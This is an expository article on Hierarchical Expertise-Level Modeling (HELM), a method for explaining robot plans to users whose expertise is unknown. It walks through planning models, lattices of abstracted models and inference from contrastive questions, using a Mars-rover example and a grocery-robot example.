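# Explaining plans to users of unknown expertise with abstracted planning models

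## Planning models and "why not this plan?" questions

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that works out which actions to take, and in what order, to reach a goal. People specify the actions available to a robot or program, the facts that hold at the start and the facts that should hold at the end. A planner then searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the starting facts to the goal. The plan can look odd to someone who has to approve it or work next to the robot. Explainable planning, a young subfield, studies how the system should answer when that person asks why.

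A good answer depends heavily on who is asking. Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2021), in *Using state abstractions to compute personalized contrastive explanations for AI agent behavior*, describe a mission controller who wants a Mars rover to observe a sandstorm but sees it head back to base. The rover could explain that a mission rule requires it to drop off its samples before going anywhere else, or that its model of motor needs recalibrating at base every 20 miles. Suppose both reasons are true and either would justify the detour. The controller will probably find the mission rule easier to understand, while an engineer may get more out of the explanation about the motors. But the rover cannot directly tell which of them is asking. Sreedharan and his co-authors developed Hierarchical Expertise-Level Modeling (HELM) to give a suitable answer despite this uncertainty.

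### How to check a plan

HELM works on a planning model, a formal description of a task. The model's smallest piece is the fluent, a fact that can be true or false, such as "the battery is above 75%". A state is the set of fluents that are true at some moment. Each action has preconditions, which determine when it can run, and effects, which add some fluents to the state and delete others. The model also includes an initial state and a goal. The format goes back to STRIPS, a planner that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson built in 1971.

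In symbols, Sreedharan and colleagues write a model as $\mathcal{M} = \langle P, S, A, I, G \rangle$. Here $P$ contains the fluents and $A$ the actions, $S$ contains every state that could arise, and the task is to get from the starting state $I$ to the goal $G$. An action $a$ can run in a state $s$ if $s$ contains all of the action's positive preconditions and none of its negative ones:

$$\mathrm{prec}_a^+ \subseteq s \quad \text{and} \quad \mathrm{prec}_a^- \cap s = \emptyset$$

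The next state is then

$$a(s) = (s \cup e_a^+) \setminus e_a^-$$

where $e_a^+$ holds the fluents that the action adds and $e_a^-$ the ones it deletes. A plan solves the model if every action can run when its turn comes and the final state contains everything in $G$.

Checking a given plan is much easier than finding one. To check a plan, a system starts from $I$ and, for each action in turn, tests the preconditions and applies the effects. The time this takes grows only polynomially with the length of the plan. But for models of this kind, even deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete, and computer scientists believe that such problems have no efficient general solution.

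The running example in the HELM papers is a rover that has to sample a rock. The example adapts a standard test problem for planners, which *The 3rd International Planning Competition* (2011) describes as a simplified version of NASA's Mars missions: rovers drive between waypoints, gather data and transmit it to a lander. In one version of that problem, actions use energy and rovers can recharge in the sun. Sreedharan and colleagues model the battery more crudely. Each operation requires a charge above some threshold, and the rover recharges by going to the lander and performing a reset.

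The rover starts at waypoint w0 with its battery not above 75%, the rock is at waypoint w1, and the goal is to have a rock sample. Sampling the rock has four preconditions: the battery is above 75%, the rover is at w1, it has a store for samples, and the store is empty. The action adds "the store is full" and "the rover has a rock sample", and it deletes "the store is empty" and "the battery is above 75%". Sreedharan and colleagues write out only this action in full, but the plan can be run with the simplest definitions of the others that fit the story: driving replaces one location with another, and resetting makes "the battery is above 75%" true.

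| Step | What must be true first | What is true afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | | Rover at w0, store empty, battery not above 75% |
| Drive from w0 to the lander | Rover at w0 | Rover at the lander |
| Reset at the lander | Rover at the lander | Battery above 75% |
| Drive from the lander to w1 | Rover at the lander | Rover at w1, battery still above 75% |
| Sample the rock | Battery above 75%, rover at w1, store present and empty | Rover has a rock sample, store full, battery no longer above 75% |

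Every precondition holds when its turn comes, and the last state contains the goal. The plan is valid.

### Two objections to the same plan

A novice asks why the rover in this plan did not drive straight to the rock. The alternative plan a user expected is called the foil, and the novice's foil is to drive from w0 to w1 and then sample. The rover can make the drive and arrives with an empty store, but it cannot take the sample because sampling also requires a battery charge above 75%, and no step in the foil charges the battery to that level.

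An engineer who knows that sampling takes power asks why the rover doesn't drive to the rock, charge from the solar cells, and then sample. Charging would make sampling possible, but the charging step fails because its own precondition is that the solar panels are active, and on this rover they are not.

The two people need different answers. If the engineer is told that sampling needs a battery above 75%, the engineer's foil still looks fine, because it includes a charging step for that reason. Telling the novice that the solar panels are off doesn't help either, since the novice never planned to use them. The rover could give both people every fact about its batteries, panels and storage, but each would then have to pick out the one fact they needed. Sreedharan and colleagues warn that in the worst case the extra detail would leave a user overwhelmed and confused.

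### What a foil adds to a bare "why?"

A question of the form "why this plan rather than that one?" is a contrastive question. Philosophers and psychologists studied such questions long before planning researchers did, and Tim Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reviews what they found. People who ask why P happened usually want to know why P happened rather than some Q that they expected, even if they never mention Q. "Foil" is the philosopher Peter Lipton's word for Q. (There are dissenters. Van Bouwel and Weber, whom the review also covers, hold that some why questions have no hidden foil and come from plain curiosity about how a fact fits into the world.)

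What counts as an answer depends on the foil, the alternative the asker has in mind. Suppose somebody asks why Elizabeth opened the door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door closed, but useless if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain either choice.

Without a foil, the explainer must either guess one or treat the question as "why P rather than not P?". Lipton argued that answering this amounts to giving all the causes of P. For the rover, that means accounting for every step and everything each step depends on. With a foil, the explainer only has to explain what differs between the two cases, and if the foil is a plan that cannot work, showing where it fails is enough.

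Miller points out that a foil is also useful because it indicates which part of the model the person does not understand. HELM relies heavily on this hint. Either the novice or the engineer could ask "Why go back to the lander?", but a foil that includes a charging step is unlikely to come from somebody who has never thought about the battery.

In a study reported in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) showed animations of three plans to 15 people with no background in planning, who wrote down every question that occurred to them. Of the 168 questions, 157 were why questions, and the researchers classed 151 (89.9%) as contrastive. For two of the animations, they had told participants to ask only about decisions and actions in the plan, which might have inflated the count. But participants also asked mostly why questions (65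 out of 67) about the animation without that instruction, so the instruction cannot explain much of the result.

The classification is a bigger worry. The largest group, with 75 questions, was "why is action A used in the plan, rather than not being used?", which singles out one action but is otherwise very nearly Lipton's "P rather than not P". Only 76 questions fall into groups where the foil specifies what should have happened instead, such as a different action or order. None of the groups consists of complete alternative plans, which HELM in its basic form takes as input. The study is good evidence that people wonder about alternatives, but rather weaker evidence that they will give the system a specific one.

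### Model reconciliation, and the assumption HELM drops

HELM grew out of model reconciliation, which explains plans by correcting differences between the user's model and the system's. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the idea with Fetch, a robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may topple over. To carry a block somewhere, its best plan is to pick up the block, tuck, move, and put the block down. Someone who does not know about the tucking sees a wasted step. The explanation adds one fact to that person's model, that the hand must be tucked before the robot can move. This makes the robot's plan optimal in the person's model too, so the explanation can leave out the torso. In general, the method searches for the smallest set of corrections that makes the system's plan optimal in the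 corrected model.

The system can run that search only if it has a user model to correct. Chakraborti and colleagues assume that it has one, written in the same planning language as its own, which they acknowledge is a simplification. A real system would have to learn the user's model, and the learned model might be in another form or at another level of abstraction. HELM does not assume that the system has the user's model at its own level of detail. It requires only that the user's model be some simplified version of the system's own, with certain fluents deleted, and the system does not need to know which version. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a book from the same research group, presents this as an option for systems that have no estimate of the user's model and no time to learn one. It separately covers explanations that hold for a set of arbitrary user models.

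According to the book, if the user is missing some facts but believes nothing false, then every requirement the user knows about is real, and the rover's plan already satisfies it. The plan therefore looks valid to the user from the start, and the explanation only has to address the foil.

The 2017 version of model reconciliation can leave the foil implicit, as the survey *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) notes, because the corrected model has to make the system's plan at least as good as every alternative. HELM needs an explicit foil and refutes only the plans that the user brings up. Sreedharan and colleagues count this as an advantage because it allows shorter explanations and lets the method scale to larger problems. That seems right for users with a specific alternative in mind, but HELM is less useful to those who only sense that the plan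 is strange.

### Where the approach comes from

Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, all at Arizona State University, described HELM in February 2018 in *Hierarchical Expertise-Level Modeling for User Specific Robot-Behavior Explanations*. Later that year they presented it at IJCAI, the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, as *Hierarchical Expertise Level Modeling for User Specific Contrastive Explanations*. The extended account appeared in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2021.

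The core idea is the same throughout, but some details differ. The 2018 rover example has no solar panels and no engineer asking about them. Its only foil includes an odd step, in which the rover drives from the lander when it isn't there. The IJCAI version allows this step because an action with unmet preconditions leaves the state unchanged and the plan continues. Under the 2021 definitions, the action cannot run and the plan fails there. The novice's and engineer's foils fail under either rule because the rover reaches the rock without enough charge to sample it.

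In their IJCAI paper, the three authors left two substantial pieces of work for later: handling users whose beliefs are wrong as well as incomplete, and running experiments with people. Sreedharan and colleagues took up both in 2021, and their experiment was a study with 28 students. They also extended the method to foils that would work but cost more than the system's plan, in tasks where the cost of an action depends on the state. Finally, they let designers build in more of what they already know about their users, such as which concepts a lay person will find easier.

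## Describing the possible users as a lattice of simplified models

The rover cannot tell whether a novice or an engineer is asking about its plan. HELM therefore represents each kind of user the designer thinks possible as a separate planning model. The model for a user who has never thought about the battery is the rover's model without the battery fluents.

### Deleting fluents

Planning researchers call this kind of simplification a projection. It removes the chosen fluents from the initial state, the goal, and the preconditions and effects of every action. Planners were using projections long before HELM, mostly to estimate how far a state is from the goal by solving a smaller problem.

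Here is the rover's sampling action before and after deleting "the battery is above 75%" and "the store is full".

| | Full model | Abstract model |
|---|---|---|
| Preconditions | Battery above 75%, rover at w1, store present, store empty | Rover at w1, store present, store empty |
| Adds | Store full, rover has a rock sample | Rover has a rock sample |
| Deletes | Store empty, battery above 75% | Store empty |

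A user with the abstract model knows that the rover must be at the rock with an empty store and that sampling uses up the store, but not that sampling takes power. (In print, the abstract action that Sreedharan and colleagues give in 2021 also lacks the precondition "the store is empty". That must be a slip, because their rule deletes only the two chosen fluents.)

Projection removes only the fluents the designer specifies. "Store full" and "store empty" are separate fluents, so deleting one leaves the other in place. To describe a user who has never thought about storage, the designer has to delete both.

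In symbols, let $\Lambda$ be the set of fluents to delete. A state $s$ becomes $s \setminus \Lambda$, the goal $G$ becomes $G \setminus \Lambda$, and an action $a$ becomes

$$a' = \langle \mathrm{prec}_a^+ \setminus \Lambda,\ \mathrm{prec}_a^- \setminus \Lambda,\ e_a^+ \setminus \Lambda,\ e_a^- \setminus \Lambda \rangle$$

### Why valid plans stay valid

Projection never makes a task look harder, since every plan that works in the full model also works in the abstract one (Sreedharan and colleagues, Theorem 1). This holds because, when the same plan runs in both models, the abstract model is in state $s \setminus \Lambda$ whenever the full model is in state $s$.

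1. This is true at the start, because projection turns the initial state $I$ into $I \setminus \Lambda$.
2. Suppose it is true just before some action $a$, and $a$ can run in the full model. Then $s$ contains all of $\mathrm{prec}_a^+$, so $s \setminus \Lambda$ contains all of $\mathrm{prec}_a^+ \setminus \Lambda$. Likewise, $s$ contains nothing from $\mathrm{prec}_a^-$, so $s \setminus \Lambda$ contains nothing from $\mathrm{prec}_a^- \setminus \Lambda$. The action can therefore run in the abstract model too.
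3. Outside $\Lambda$, both versions of the action add and delete exactly the same fluents. The next abstract state is therefore the next full state with $\Lambda$ removed:

$$\big((s \setminus \Lambda) \cup (e_a^+ \setminus \Lambda)\big) \setminus (e_a^- \setminus \Lambda) = \big((s \cup e_a^+) \setminus e_a^-\big) \setminus \Lambda$$

4. Repeating the last two steps carries the claim through to the end of the plan. The final full state contains $G$, so the final abstract state contains $G \setminus \Lambda$, which is the abstract goal.

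A plan that works in a simplified model can fail in the full model, as the novice's foil does. With the battery fluent deleted, the rover can drive to w1 and sample, because it arrives with an empty store and the abstract action requires nothing else.

The argument also applies if the starting model is already abstract, so deleting more fluents, which represents a less informed user, can only enlarge the set of plans that seem to work. Researchers call such an abstraction complete because it keeps all the real plans, while a sound abstraction admits no false ones. HELM requires only completeness, so a method as crude as deletion is enough.

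The 2018 versions used a more complicated rule. Because they let a plan continue past an action that cannot run, simply deleting a fluent could make a valid plan fail. Suppose the rover has one store, its goal is a soil sample, and taking soil also requires an empty store. A plan might have the rover try to sample a rock with a low battery, which does nothing, then recharge and go and sample the soil. This plan works in the full model. With the battery fluent deleted, the attempt on the rock succeeds and fills the store, so the rover can no longer take the soil.

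In 2018, Sreedharan and colleagues covered both possibilities by making some effects nondeterministic. If a deleted fluent was a precondition of an action, the action's remaining effects might or might not happen. In their example, emptying the store normally requires it to be full, so once "the store is full" is deleted, the action may or may not leave the store empty.

The rule builds on *Metaphysics of Planning Domain Descriptions* (Srivastava, Russell and Pinto, 2016), a paper on what goes wrong when people simplify real tasks for planners. In one example, a robot picks up a block and places it somewhere else. If the model no longer records whether the block is in the gripper, placing the block may or may not move it. A planner that has to allow for the worse outcome cannot find a plan that is sure to move the block, although the real task is easy.

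Under the 2021 rule, a plan stops at an action that cannot run, so the abstract model has to reproduce only the cases where the action runs. Plain deletion reproduces all of those cases.

It is unclear how much the experiments relied on the nondeterministic rule. In February 2018, Sreedharan and colleagues described the abstract models in their experiments as nondeterministic. In the IJCAI version, which has the same table of results, they wrote that they had simply deleted the fluents, and that this was safe because the test problems had no conditional effects or negative preconditions. The soil plan has neither and still breaks, so their reason holds only for plans in which every action can run.

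### Arranging the models

A model lattice relates the designer's abstract models to one another. In HELM, it is a tuple $\mathcal{L} = \langle \mathbb{M}, \mathbb{E}, \mathbb{P}, \ell \rangle$. $\mathbb{P}$ contains the fluents that a user might lack, and $\mathbb{M}$ contains the system's full model and abstract versions of it. An edge in $\mathbb{E}$ joins two models if deleting a single fluent from one produces the other, and $\ell$ labels the edge with that fluent.

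The full model is at the bottom of the lattice. Moving up an edge deletes a fluent, and moving back down restores it, as telling the user about the fluent does. The resulting model doesn't depend on the order of deletions or on whether the same fluent is deleted twice.

Three uncertain fluents, "battery above 75%", "store full" and "solar panels active", give a lattice of eight models. The full model at the bottom keeps all three fluents. Above it are three models that each lack one fluent, then three that each lack two, and at the top one that lacks all three. Twelve edges connect the models, like the edges of a cube balanced on one corner. An engineer who knows everything except the panel fluent is one step above the bottom. A novice who lacks all three fluents is at the top, and telling the novice about the battery moves them one step down, to the model that lacks only the other two.

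This is a complete lattice, meaning that it has one model for every subset of the uncertain fluents, or $2^n$ models for $n$ fluents. Ten fluents give 1,024 models and 20 give more than a million, so any practical search for an explanation has to avoid visiting most of them.

HELM's main results require the lattice to be proposition-conserving, which is a weaker condition than completeness. Sreedharan and colleagues call a lattice proposition-conserving if, for every model in it and every uncertain fluent that model lacks, the lattice also contains the model with that fluent restored. So whichever missing fluent the system explains, the user's updated model is also in the lattice.

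The designer can remove the top of the cube without breaking this condition, because explanations only move a user down and so never lead to the top. Removing it rules out users who lack all three fluents. Removing the model that lacks only the battery fluent, however, would break the condition. A user who lacks both the battery and the panels, and who is then told about the panels, should move to that model, which the designer has removed.

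Removing the top of the cube leaves three most abstract models instead of one. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that the result is no longer a lattice in the mathematical sense, but they keep the name for convenience. A proposition-conserving lattice is also easy to specify, because the designer supplies only the full model and the most abstract ones, and a program can generate the models in between.

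### What the designer has to decide

In the rover example, a user may or may not understand five fluents: whether the battery is above 25%, 50% and 75%, whether the store is full, and whether the solar panels are active. The designer assumes that every user understands everything else, such as where the rover is and whether it has a sample.

Leaving out a fluent that some users lack is a worse mistake than including one that they all know. If the designer assumes that everybody knows about the 75% threshold, the novice's foil fails in every model in the lattice, and the system has no candidate model for that user. Including an unnecessary fluent only doubles the size of a complete lattice, which still contains the user's real model.

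A complete lattice over these five fluents would have 32 models, some of which describe unlikely users. One describes a user who knows that rock sampling needs a charge above 75% but has no concept of a charge above 25%. Projection treats the thresholds as unrelated, although anyone who understands one probably understands them all. Sreedharan and colleagues draw a smaller lattice for the rover, with no single model at the top.

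The designer can also delete whole predicates instead of individual fluents. A predicate is a template for fluents, such as "rover r has a soil analysis from waypoint w", which yields a separate fluent for each combination of rover and waypoint. Two rovers and five waypoints give ten fluents, and a complete lattice over them has 1,024 models. Treating the predicate as one unit leaves two models, one for users who have the concept and one for users who don't.

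Representing what a user doesn't know as whole missing predicates works well when the user lacks a concept. In one test problem, for example, the simulated user believes that the rover can transmit information about a sample without collecting one first, and the system restores the soil-analysis predicate. The approach works less well when the user lacks a single fact, such as someone who understands soil analysis but doesn't know that a particular rover lacks the analysis from a particular waypoint.

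In their main experiments, Sreedharan and colleagues built the lattice for each problem from a randomly chosen half of its predicates. The number of predicates ranged from three in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, to 12 in the rover problems, so a complete lattice would have between eight and 4,096 models. Choosing at random is a reasonable way to test the search algorithms, but it leaves open whether a designer could identify the fluents that a real group of users lacks, and the whole method depends on that.

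### Putting easy concepts first

Designers may also know that some concepts are easier to understand than others. Sreedharan and colleagues give the example of a household robot that puts away groceries. Some of its constraints are storage rules, such as putting medicines in the medicine cabinet and condiments on the kitchen shelves. Others limit how the arm can grasp an object and which parts of the workspace it can reach. Anybody can understand the storage rules, but understanding the movement constraints in detail takes some knowledge of robotics.

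The designer can build assumptions about what users know into the lattice by fixing the order in which projection deletes fluents. Starting from the full model, projection deletes the details of movement first and the storage rules last. Suppose only three fluents are uncertain: a storage rule, "the shelf is reachable", and "this grasp works". The ordered lattice is then a chain of four models. The top model has none of the three fluents, the next has the storage rule, the next adds reachability, and the full model adds the grasp. The lattice therefore includes no model of a user who understands grasps but doesn't know where the medicine goes.

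The chain has half as many models as the cube, but it is not proposition-conserving. If the system tells a user at the top about the grasp alone, the user's new model is not in the chain. An explanation that stays inside the chain has to include the storage rule and reachability before the grasp, even if neither is relevant to the user's question. Separating the fluents that matter from those included only to stay inside the chain is also hard, particularly when the user has raised several foils. The designer also has to write out the whole lattice by hand, and the system cannot use the faster search methods that rely on conservation.

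The designer can still write an ordered lattice if the system searches a larger one, which Sreedharan and colleagues call its completion. The completion adds the models and edges needed to make the lattice proposition-conserving. Completing the four-model chain restores all eight models of the cube. The system can create the extra models during the search instead of building them all in advance.

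Of course, the completion by itself throws away the order that the designer wanted. To put it back, the system adds a penalty to the cost of explaining each fluent $p$:

$$C_{\mathcal{L}}(p) = C_p + \max_{M \in \mathbb{M}_{\min}} L(p, M)$$

$C_p$ is the ordinary cost of explaining the fluent, which HELM measures by counting the changes to the user's model. $\mathbb{M}_{\min}$ contains the most abstract models in the lattice in which the user's foils still work. The penalty $L(p, M)$ is proportional to the lowest cost of any set of fluents that includes $p$ and leads from $M$ to a model in the designer's original lattice.

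Suppose that each of the three grocery fluents has an explanation cost of 1, the model at the top of the chain is the only candidate, and the constant of proportionality is 1.

| Fluent | Cheapest set that stays in the chain | Penalty | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage rule | Storage rule | 1 | 2 |
| Shelf is reachable | Storage rule, shelf is reachable | 2 | 3 |
| This grasp works | All three | 3 | 4 |

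The grasp is now twice as expensive as the storage rule, but the system can explain it without mentioning the other two.

The penalty makes the system prefer easy concepts, but it does not seem to ensure, as Sreedharan and colleagues claim, that the system considers a fluent only after the ones higher up. Suppose that a user raises two foils, and that the system can refute them either with the storage rule and reachability together or with the grasp alone. If costs add up, the easy pair costs 5 and the grasp costs 4, so the system chooses the grasp. A larger constant does not change this, because it raises both totals by the same amount. If the ordinary costs differ a lot and the constant is small, even a single hard fluent can have a lower total cost than a single easy one. Preferring easy concepts may still be good enough for many designers.

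The system is also somewhat slower, because it has to consult the designer's lattice to work out each cost. It may be able to calculate the costs beforehand, since the designer provides that lattice at the start. Sreedharan and colleagues did not measure the slowdown. They also did not test ordered lattices separately, reasoning that the completion turns them into the kind already tested.

### The grocery robot in practice

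The grocery example comes from a demonstration on a real Fetch robot, the same type that appears in the work on model reconciliation. In *Plan Explanation Through Search in an Abstract Model Space* (2018), Sreedharan, Madhusoodanan and colleagues had the robot put away a bottle of tablets, a can of energy drink and a jar of sugar. The tablets belonged in the medicine cabinet, the sugar belonged on a high pantry shelf, and the drink was for a person.

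The robot could not find a way to pick up the sugar jar from where it stood on the table that would also let it place the jar on the high shelf. So it planned to deal with the tablets and the drink itself and have a person finish putting away the sugar.

In the robot's full model, picking something up requires a suitable gripper pose and a collision-free path for the arm. The researchers simplified this in stages, first replacing the exact positions and paths with symbols, and then grouping the poses by whether the robot would grasp the bottom, middle or top of the object. At a higher level, they merged the conditions on poses and collisions into a single fluent, "reachable". In an intermediate model with almost no geometry, the robot needs only an empty hand, the item in its place, and a reachable location to pick up the item.

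The demonstration included two imagined users, one naive and one expert. The naive user asks why the robot doesn't finish the job without help, and the robot answers using the "reachable" fluent. The expert proposes a specific grasp on the lower part of the jar. "Not reachable" would be a poor reply because the expert has just suggested a way to reach it, so the robot explains that its arm would hit the table and can also show the collision in a simulation.

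The two answers are clearly at different levels, and the system produced them for a working robot with a real motion planner. But the researchers supplied both foils and did not test whether a real novice or expert would find the answers helpful. The models also go beyond projection, because merging several geometric conditions into "reachable" creates a new fluent, but Theorem 1 covers only the deletion of existing ones. A designer who merges fluents has to check separately that every valid plan still works in the simpler model.

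### People who do not fit the lattice

Projection either keeps a fluent in the model or removes it entirely. A user in the lattice who knows about the 75% threshold therefore knows every action that needs it, every action that changes it, and whether it holds at the start, whereas real users often know only some of this.

Suppose a rover with two stores has to sample both rock and soil, and each operation requires a charge above 75%. A user knows this but doesn't realise that sampling the rock drains the battery below the threshold. They suggest recharging once and then taking both samples. This foil works only in models that lack the battery fluent, so the system treats the user as knowing nothing about the threshold and explains all of its uses. The explanation corrects the mistake, but the user has to find the one new fact among several familiar ones.

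Other gaps in a user's knowledge are more serious. A user might know that sampling needs a high charge but not that a reset at the lander provides it. To this user the rover's plan looks broken, because the rover goes to the lander for no reason and then tries to sample with a low battery. No model in the lattice describes this user, because by Theorem 1 the plan works in every one of them. Projection cannot remove the reset's effect on the charge without also removing the charge requirement for sampling.

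*How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans* (Krarup, Coles and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about which details people leave out when they simplify a planning problem. The researchers asked 20 people to explain why adding a constraint to a task made the plan worse or the task impossible. They extracted 265 simplifications from 160 explanations. Each simplification corresponded to a detail that could be removed from the problem. The detail was a precondition in 114 cases and an action's duration, which HELM's basic models do not include, in 101.

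The preconditions are harder to interpret. Participants often mentioned the precondition that a rover can transmit data only from a place where the lander is visible. If only one action depends on that fluent, removing the precondition has nearly the same effect as removing the fluent. But several actions share a fluent like the battery threshold, so removing it changes all of them, while removing a precondition changes only one. The participants were also giving explanations rather than receiving them, so the study is only indirect evidence about what users lack. Still, it suggests that people tend to think about individual rules for specific actions, which are finer units than fluents.

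HELM could in principle use the finer unit. Removing one precondition from one action never stops a valid plan from working, so the guarantee behind Theorem 1 would still hold. But the designer would then have a separate uncertainty for every action-precondition pair, and each one would double the number of models.

The lattice also cannot represent false beliefs, although some of them do not stop an explanation from working. HELM models the engineer who wants to charge from the solar cells as having no concept of whether the panels are active. A more natural guess is that the engineer understands the concept but wrongly thinks the panels are on. Both engineers would raise the same foil, and the same explanation would correct both, because it states that charging needs active panels and that these panels are off.

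Deleting fluents can never make the task look harder than it is, so it cannot represent a user who thinks that the charger at the lander has failed and therefore expects the rover's plan to fail. In 2021, Sreedharan and colleagues partly relaxed the ban on false beliefs by treating every fluent in the model as something the user might be wrong about.

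## Inferring what the user knows from the question

People do not usually suggest plans that they know will fail. When a novice asks why the rover did not drive straight to the rock and sample it, HELM therefore assumes that this foil works in the novice's model, and it excludes every model in which the foil fails.

### Counting the models that remain

A complete lattice over the rover's five uncertain fluents (the three battery thresholds, the store and the solar panels) has 32 models. If driving needs no charge, as in the simple version of the example, the novice's foil fails only at the sampling step, and only in models that include the 75% threshold. The system excludes the 16 models that include this threshold and keeps the other 16, in which the user does not know about it.

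The engineer's foil, which includes charging from the solar cells, fails in the 16 models that include the panel fluent. The charging step satisfies the 75% threshold, so the threshold causes no failures. This foil therefore also leaves 16 models, though not the same ones.

The counting is this simple because each fluent acts alone. An action in the foil might need a fluent that is false at that point, or the foil might end without a fluent that the goal requires. Either way, the result depends only on that fluent's starting value and on which actions in the foil add or delete it. An uncertain fluent therefore breaks a foil in every model that includes the fluent, or in none of them. If $r$ of the $n$ uncertain fluents break the foil, the user must lack all $r$ and may or may not know each of the others, which leaves

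$$2^{\,n-r}$$

models in a complete lattice. If the user raises several foils, $r$ counts the fluents that break at least one of them. Somebody who raised both the novice's and the engineer's foils would lack two fluents for certain, leaving eight models.

The count is less helpful at the extremes. If no fluent makes the foil fail, the foil also works in the full model, and the system cannot rule anyone out. If the foil fails because of a fluent that the designer assumed everyone knows, such as the rover's location, no candidate is left.

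A person would learn more than HELM does from the engineer's question. Somebody who suggests charging before sampling presumably knows that sampling takes power. But the foil also works in a model without the 75% threshold, where charging is merely unnecessary, so HELM doesn't rule that model out. Eight of the engineer's 16 remaining models include the threshold, and HELM could narrow the set to those eight by assuming that users never suggest unnecessary steps. It doesn't assume this, so it can infer from a foil that a user lacks a fluent but never that they know one. The assumption would be risky, because people may well add a step just to be safe.

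### Testing only the top of the lattice

The system does not have to run the foil in all 32 models. Let $F$ be the set of foils that the user has raised. The candidates are the models in which all of them work:

$$\mathbb{M}_{\mathrm{sat}} = \{\mathcal{M} \in \mathbb{M} : \text{every foil in } F \text{ solves } \mathcal{M}\}$$

The most abstract candidates are the members of $\mathbb{M}_{\mathrm{sat}}$ with no other member above them. Sreedharan and colleagues call them the minimal abstracting set and observe that they are always at the top of the lattice. By Theorem 1, a foil that works in one model also works in every simpler version of it, so any candidate lower down has a top model above it that is also a candidate.

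The system finds the most abstract candidate models by running the foils in the top models and keeping those in which every foil works. It can ignore more detailed candidates, because an explanation that refutes the foils for users with the most abstract candidate models also refutes them for better-informed users. A complete lattice has only one top model, so the system runs each foil once, however many models lie below.

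A lattice with several top models shows the test doing some real work. Take the cube over the 75% threshold, the store and the panels, with its top removed. Its three most abstract models each lack two of the fluents:

| Top model lacks | Novice's foil | Engineer's foil |
|---|---|---|
| Battery threshold and store | Works | Fails |
| Battery threshold and panels | Works | Works |
| Store and panels | Fails | Works |

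The novice's foil rules out users who know about the battery, and the engineer's foil rules out users who know about the panels. In Sreedharan and colleagues' larger rover lattice, seven models remain after the novice's foil, and two of them are most abstract candidates.

### How much the system learns about expertise

In a complete lattice, the system learns almost nothing about the user from the test. The single top model lacks every uncertain fluent, so a foil can fail there only because of something everyone is assumed to know. For any other foil, the top model remains the single most abstract candidate. The rover therefore assigns that model to both the novice and the engineer, and prepares its answer for the least informed person who could have asked. The two still get different answers, but only because their foils fail for different reasons.

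The HELM papers describe the method more ambitiously. In 2018, Sreedharan and colleagues wrote that their algorithm "estimates the human model before searching for an explanation". In 2021, Sreedharan and colleagues said the system could estimate a user's level of expertise from their questions, and possibly from earlier interactions, and then pitch its explanation close to that level. They also counted the attempt to locate the user's model in the lattice as one way the explanations are tailored to a person's background.

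"Estimate" is a fair word when the lattice has several top models, because the foil can rule some of them out. Even then, the system chooses only among the least informed users whom the designer allowed for. With a complete lattice, it is more accurate to say that the method finds an explanation that works whoever is asking, which is arguably better than estimating what the user knows when a rover has only one question to go on.

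### What changes over several exchanges

The system can be more confident that the user knows facts it has already explained. For example, the novice might hear about the 75% threshold and then suggest the engineer's idea of using the solar cells.

| Event | Models that could describe the user |
|---|---|
| Nobody has asked anything | 32 |
| The novice suggests driving straight to the rock | 16, all without the 75% threshold |
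| The rover explains the threshold | 16, all with the threshold |
| The novice suggests charging from the solar cells | 8, with the threshold but without the panels |
| The rover explains the panels | 8, with both |

The first explanation restores the threshold in each candidate, which turns the candidates into the 16 models that the foil had excluded, so their number stays the same. After two exchanges, the novice has heard about the threshold and the panels, because the rover explained both. The exchanges provide no information about whether the novice knows the other three fluents, and the candidate with the fewest fluents still lacks all three.

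Sreedharan and colleagues showed in 2018 that the system can update the set of most abstract candidates after each explanation by restoring the explained fluent in each one, without going back to the lattice.

Once the system has refuted a foil, later explanations in HELM cannot make it work again, because they only add detail. By Theorem 1, a foil that works in a more detailed model also works in the simpler one. Model reconciliation does not always guarantee that a foil stays refuted, because a later correction can undo an earlier explanation.

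All of this assumes that people remember and believe what the system tells them. Sreedharan and colleagues tested simplified explanations on students playing a box-pushing puzzle. When a student receiving these explanations made several invalid moves in a row, each new explanation also included the predicates from the earlier ones, so the student had less to remember.

### An expert who asks carelessly

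A tired engineer who knows all about the battery might still ask why the rover did not drive straight to the rock. HELM would then exclude every model with the 75% threshold, including the engineer's real one.

This does little harm for a single question. The engineer gets an unnecessary explanation, which works as a reminder. Once the rover has given it, all the candidate models include the threshold, and the engineer's real model is among them again.

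The mistake can matter later if the system carries its exclusions forward. In the earlier cube without its top, a user might understand the battery but lack both the store and panel fluents, and carelessly ask the novice's question. The system excludes the user's model and explains the battery, which leaves only candidate models that lack at most one of the other two fluents. Then the user sincerely suggests driving to the rock, emptying the store, charging from the solar cells and sampling. The rover cannot empty a store that isn't full, and it cannot charge with the panels off. This foil works only in a model that lacks both fluents, and the system has already excluded every such model.

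The system can easily fix this by keeping the fluents it has explained and discarding its exclusions after each exchange. Every model in the lattice then comes back with the explained fluents restored. This loses some information about sincere users, but with a complete lattice the system wasn't using that information anyway.

A probabilistic system would treat the careless question as evidence, without ruling anybody out. Suppose that novices and experts are equally likely to be asking, that novices ask the naive question 60% of the time, and that experts ask it 10% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the asker is an expert is

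$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.1}{0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.6} = \frac{1}{7} \approx 14\%$$

Strict exclusion is the special case in which experts never ask naive questions, so the answer is 0%. Whether the figure is 0% or 14% hardly affects the content of the first reply, because the battery fact answers the naive question whoever asks it. It could affect how the system presents that fact, perhaps as a short reminder with the details on request.

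The gap also widens where most people are experts. If nine out of ten people in a control room are engineers, there is still a 60% chance that an engineer asked the same naive question. Probabilities also let us learn from the engineer's charging step, which strict exclusion, as described above, can't use. If 20% of experts but only 2% of novices would suggest charging from the solar cells, then with equal priors, someone who suggests it has about a 91% chance of being an expert.

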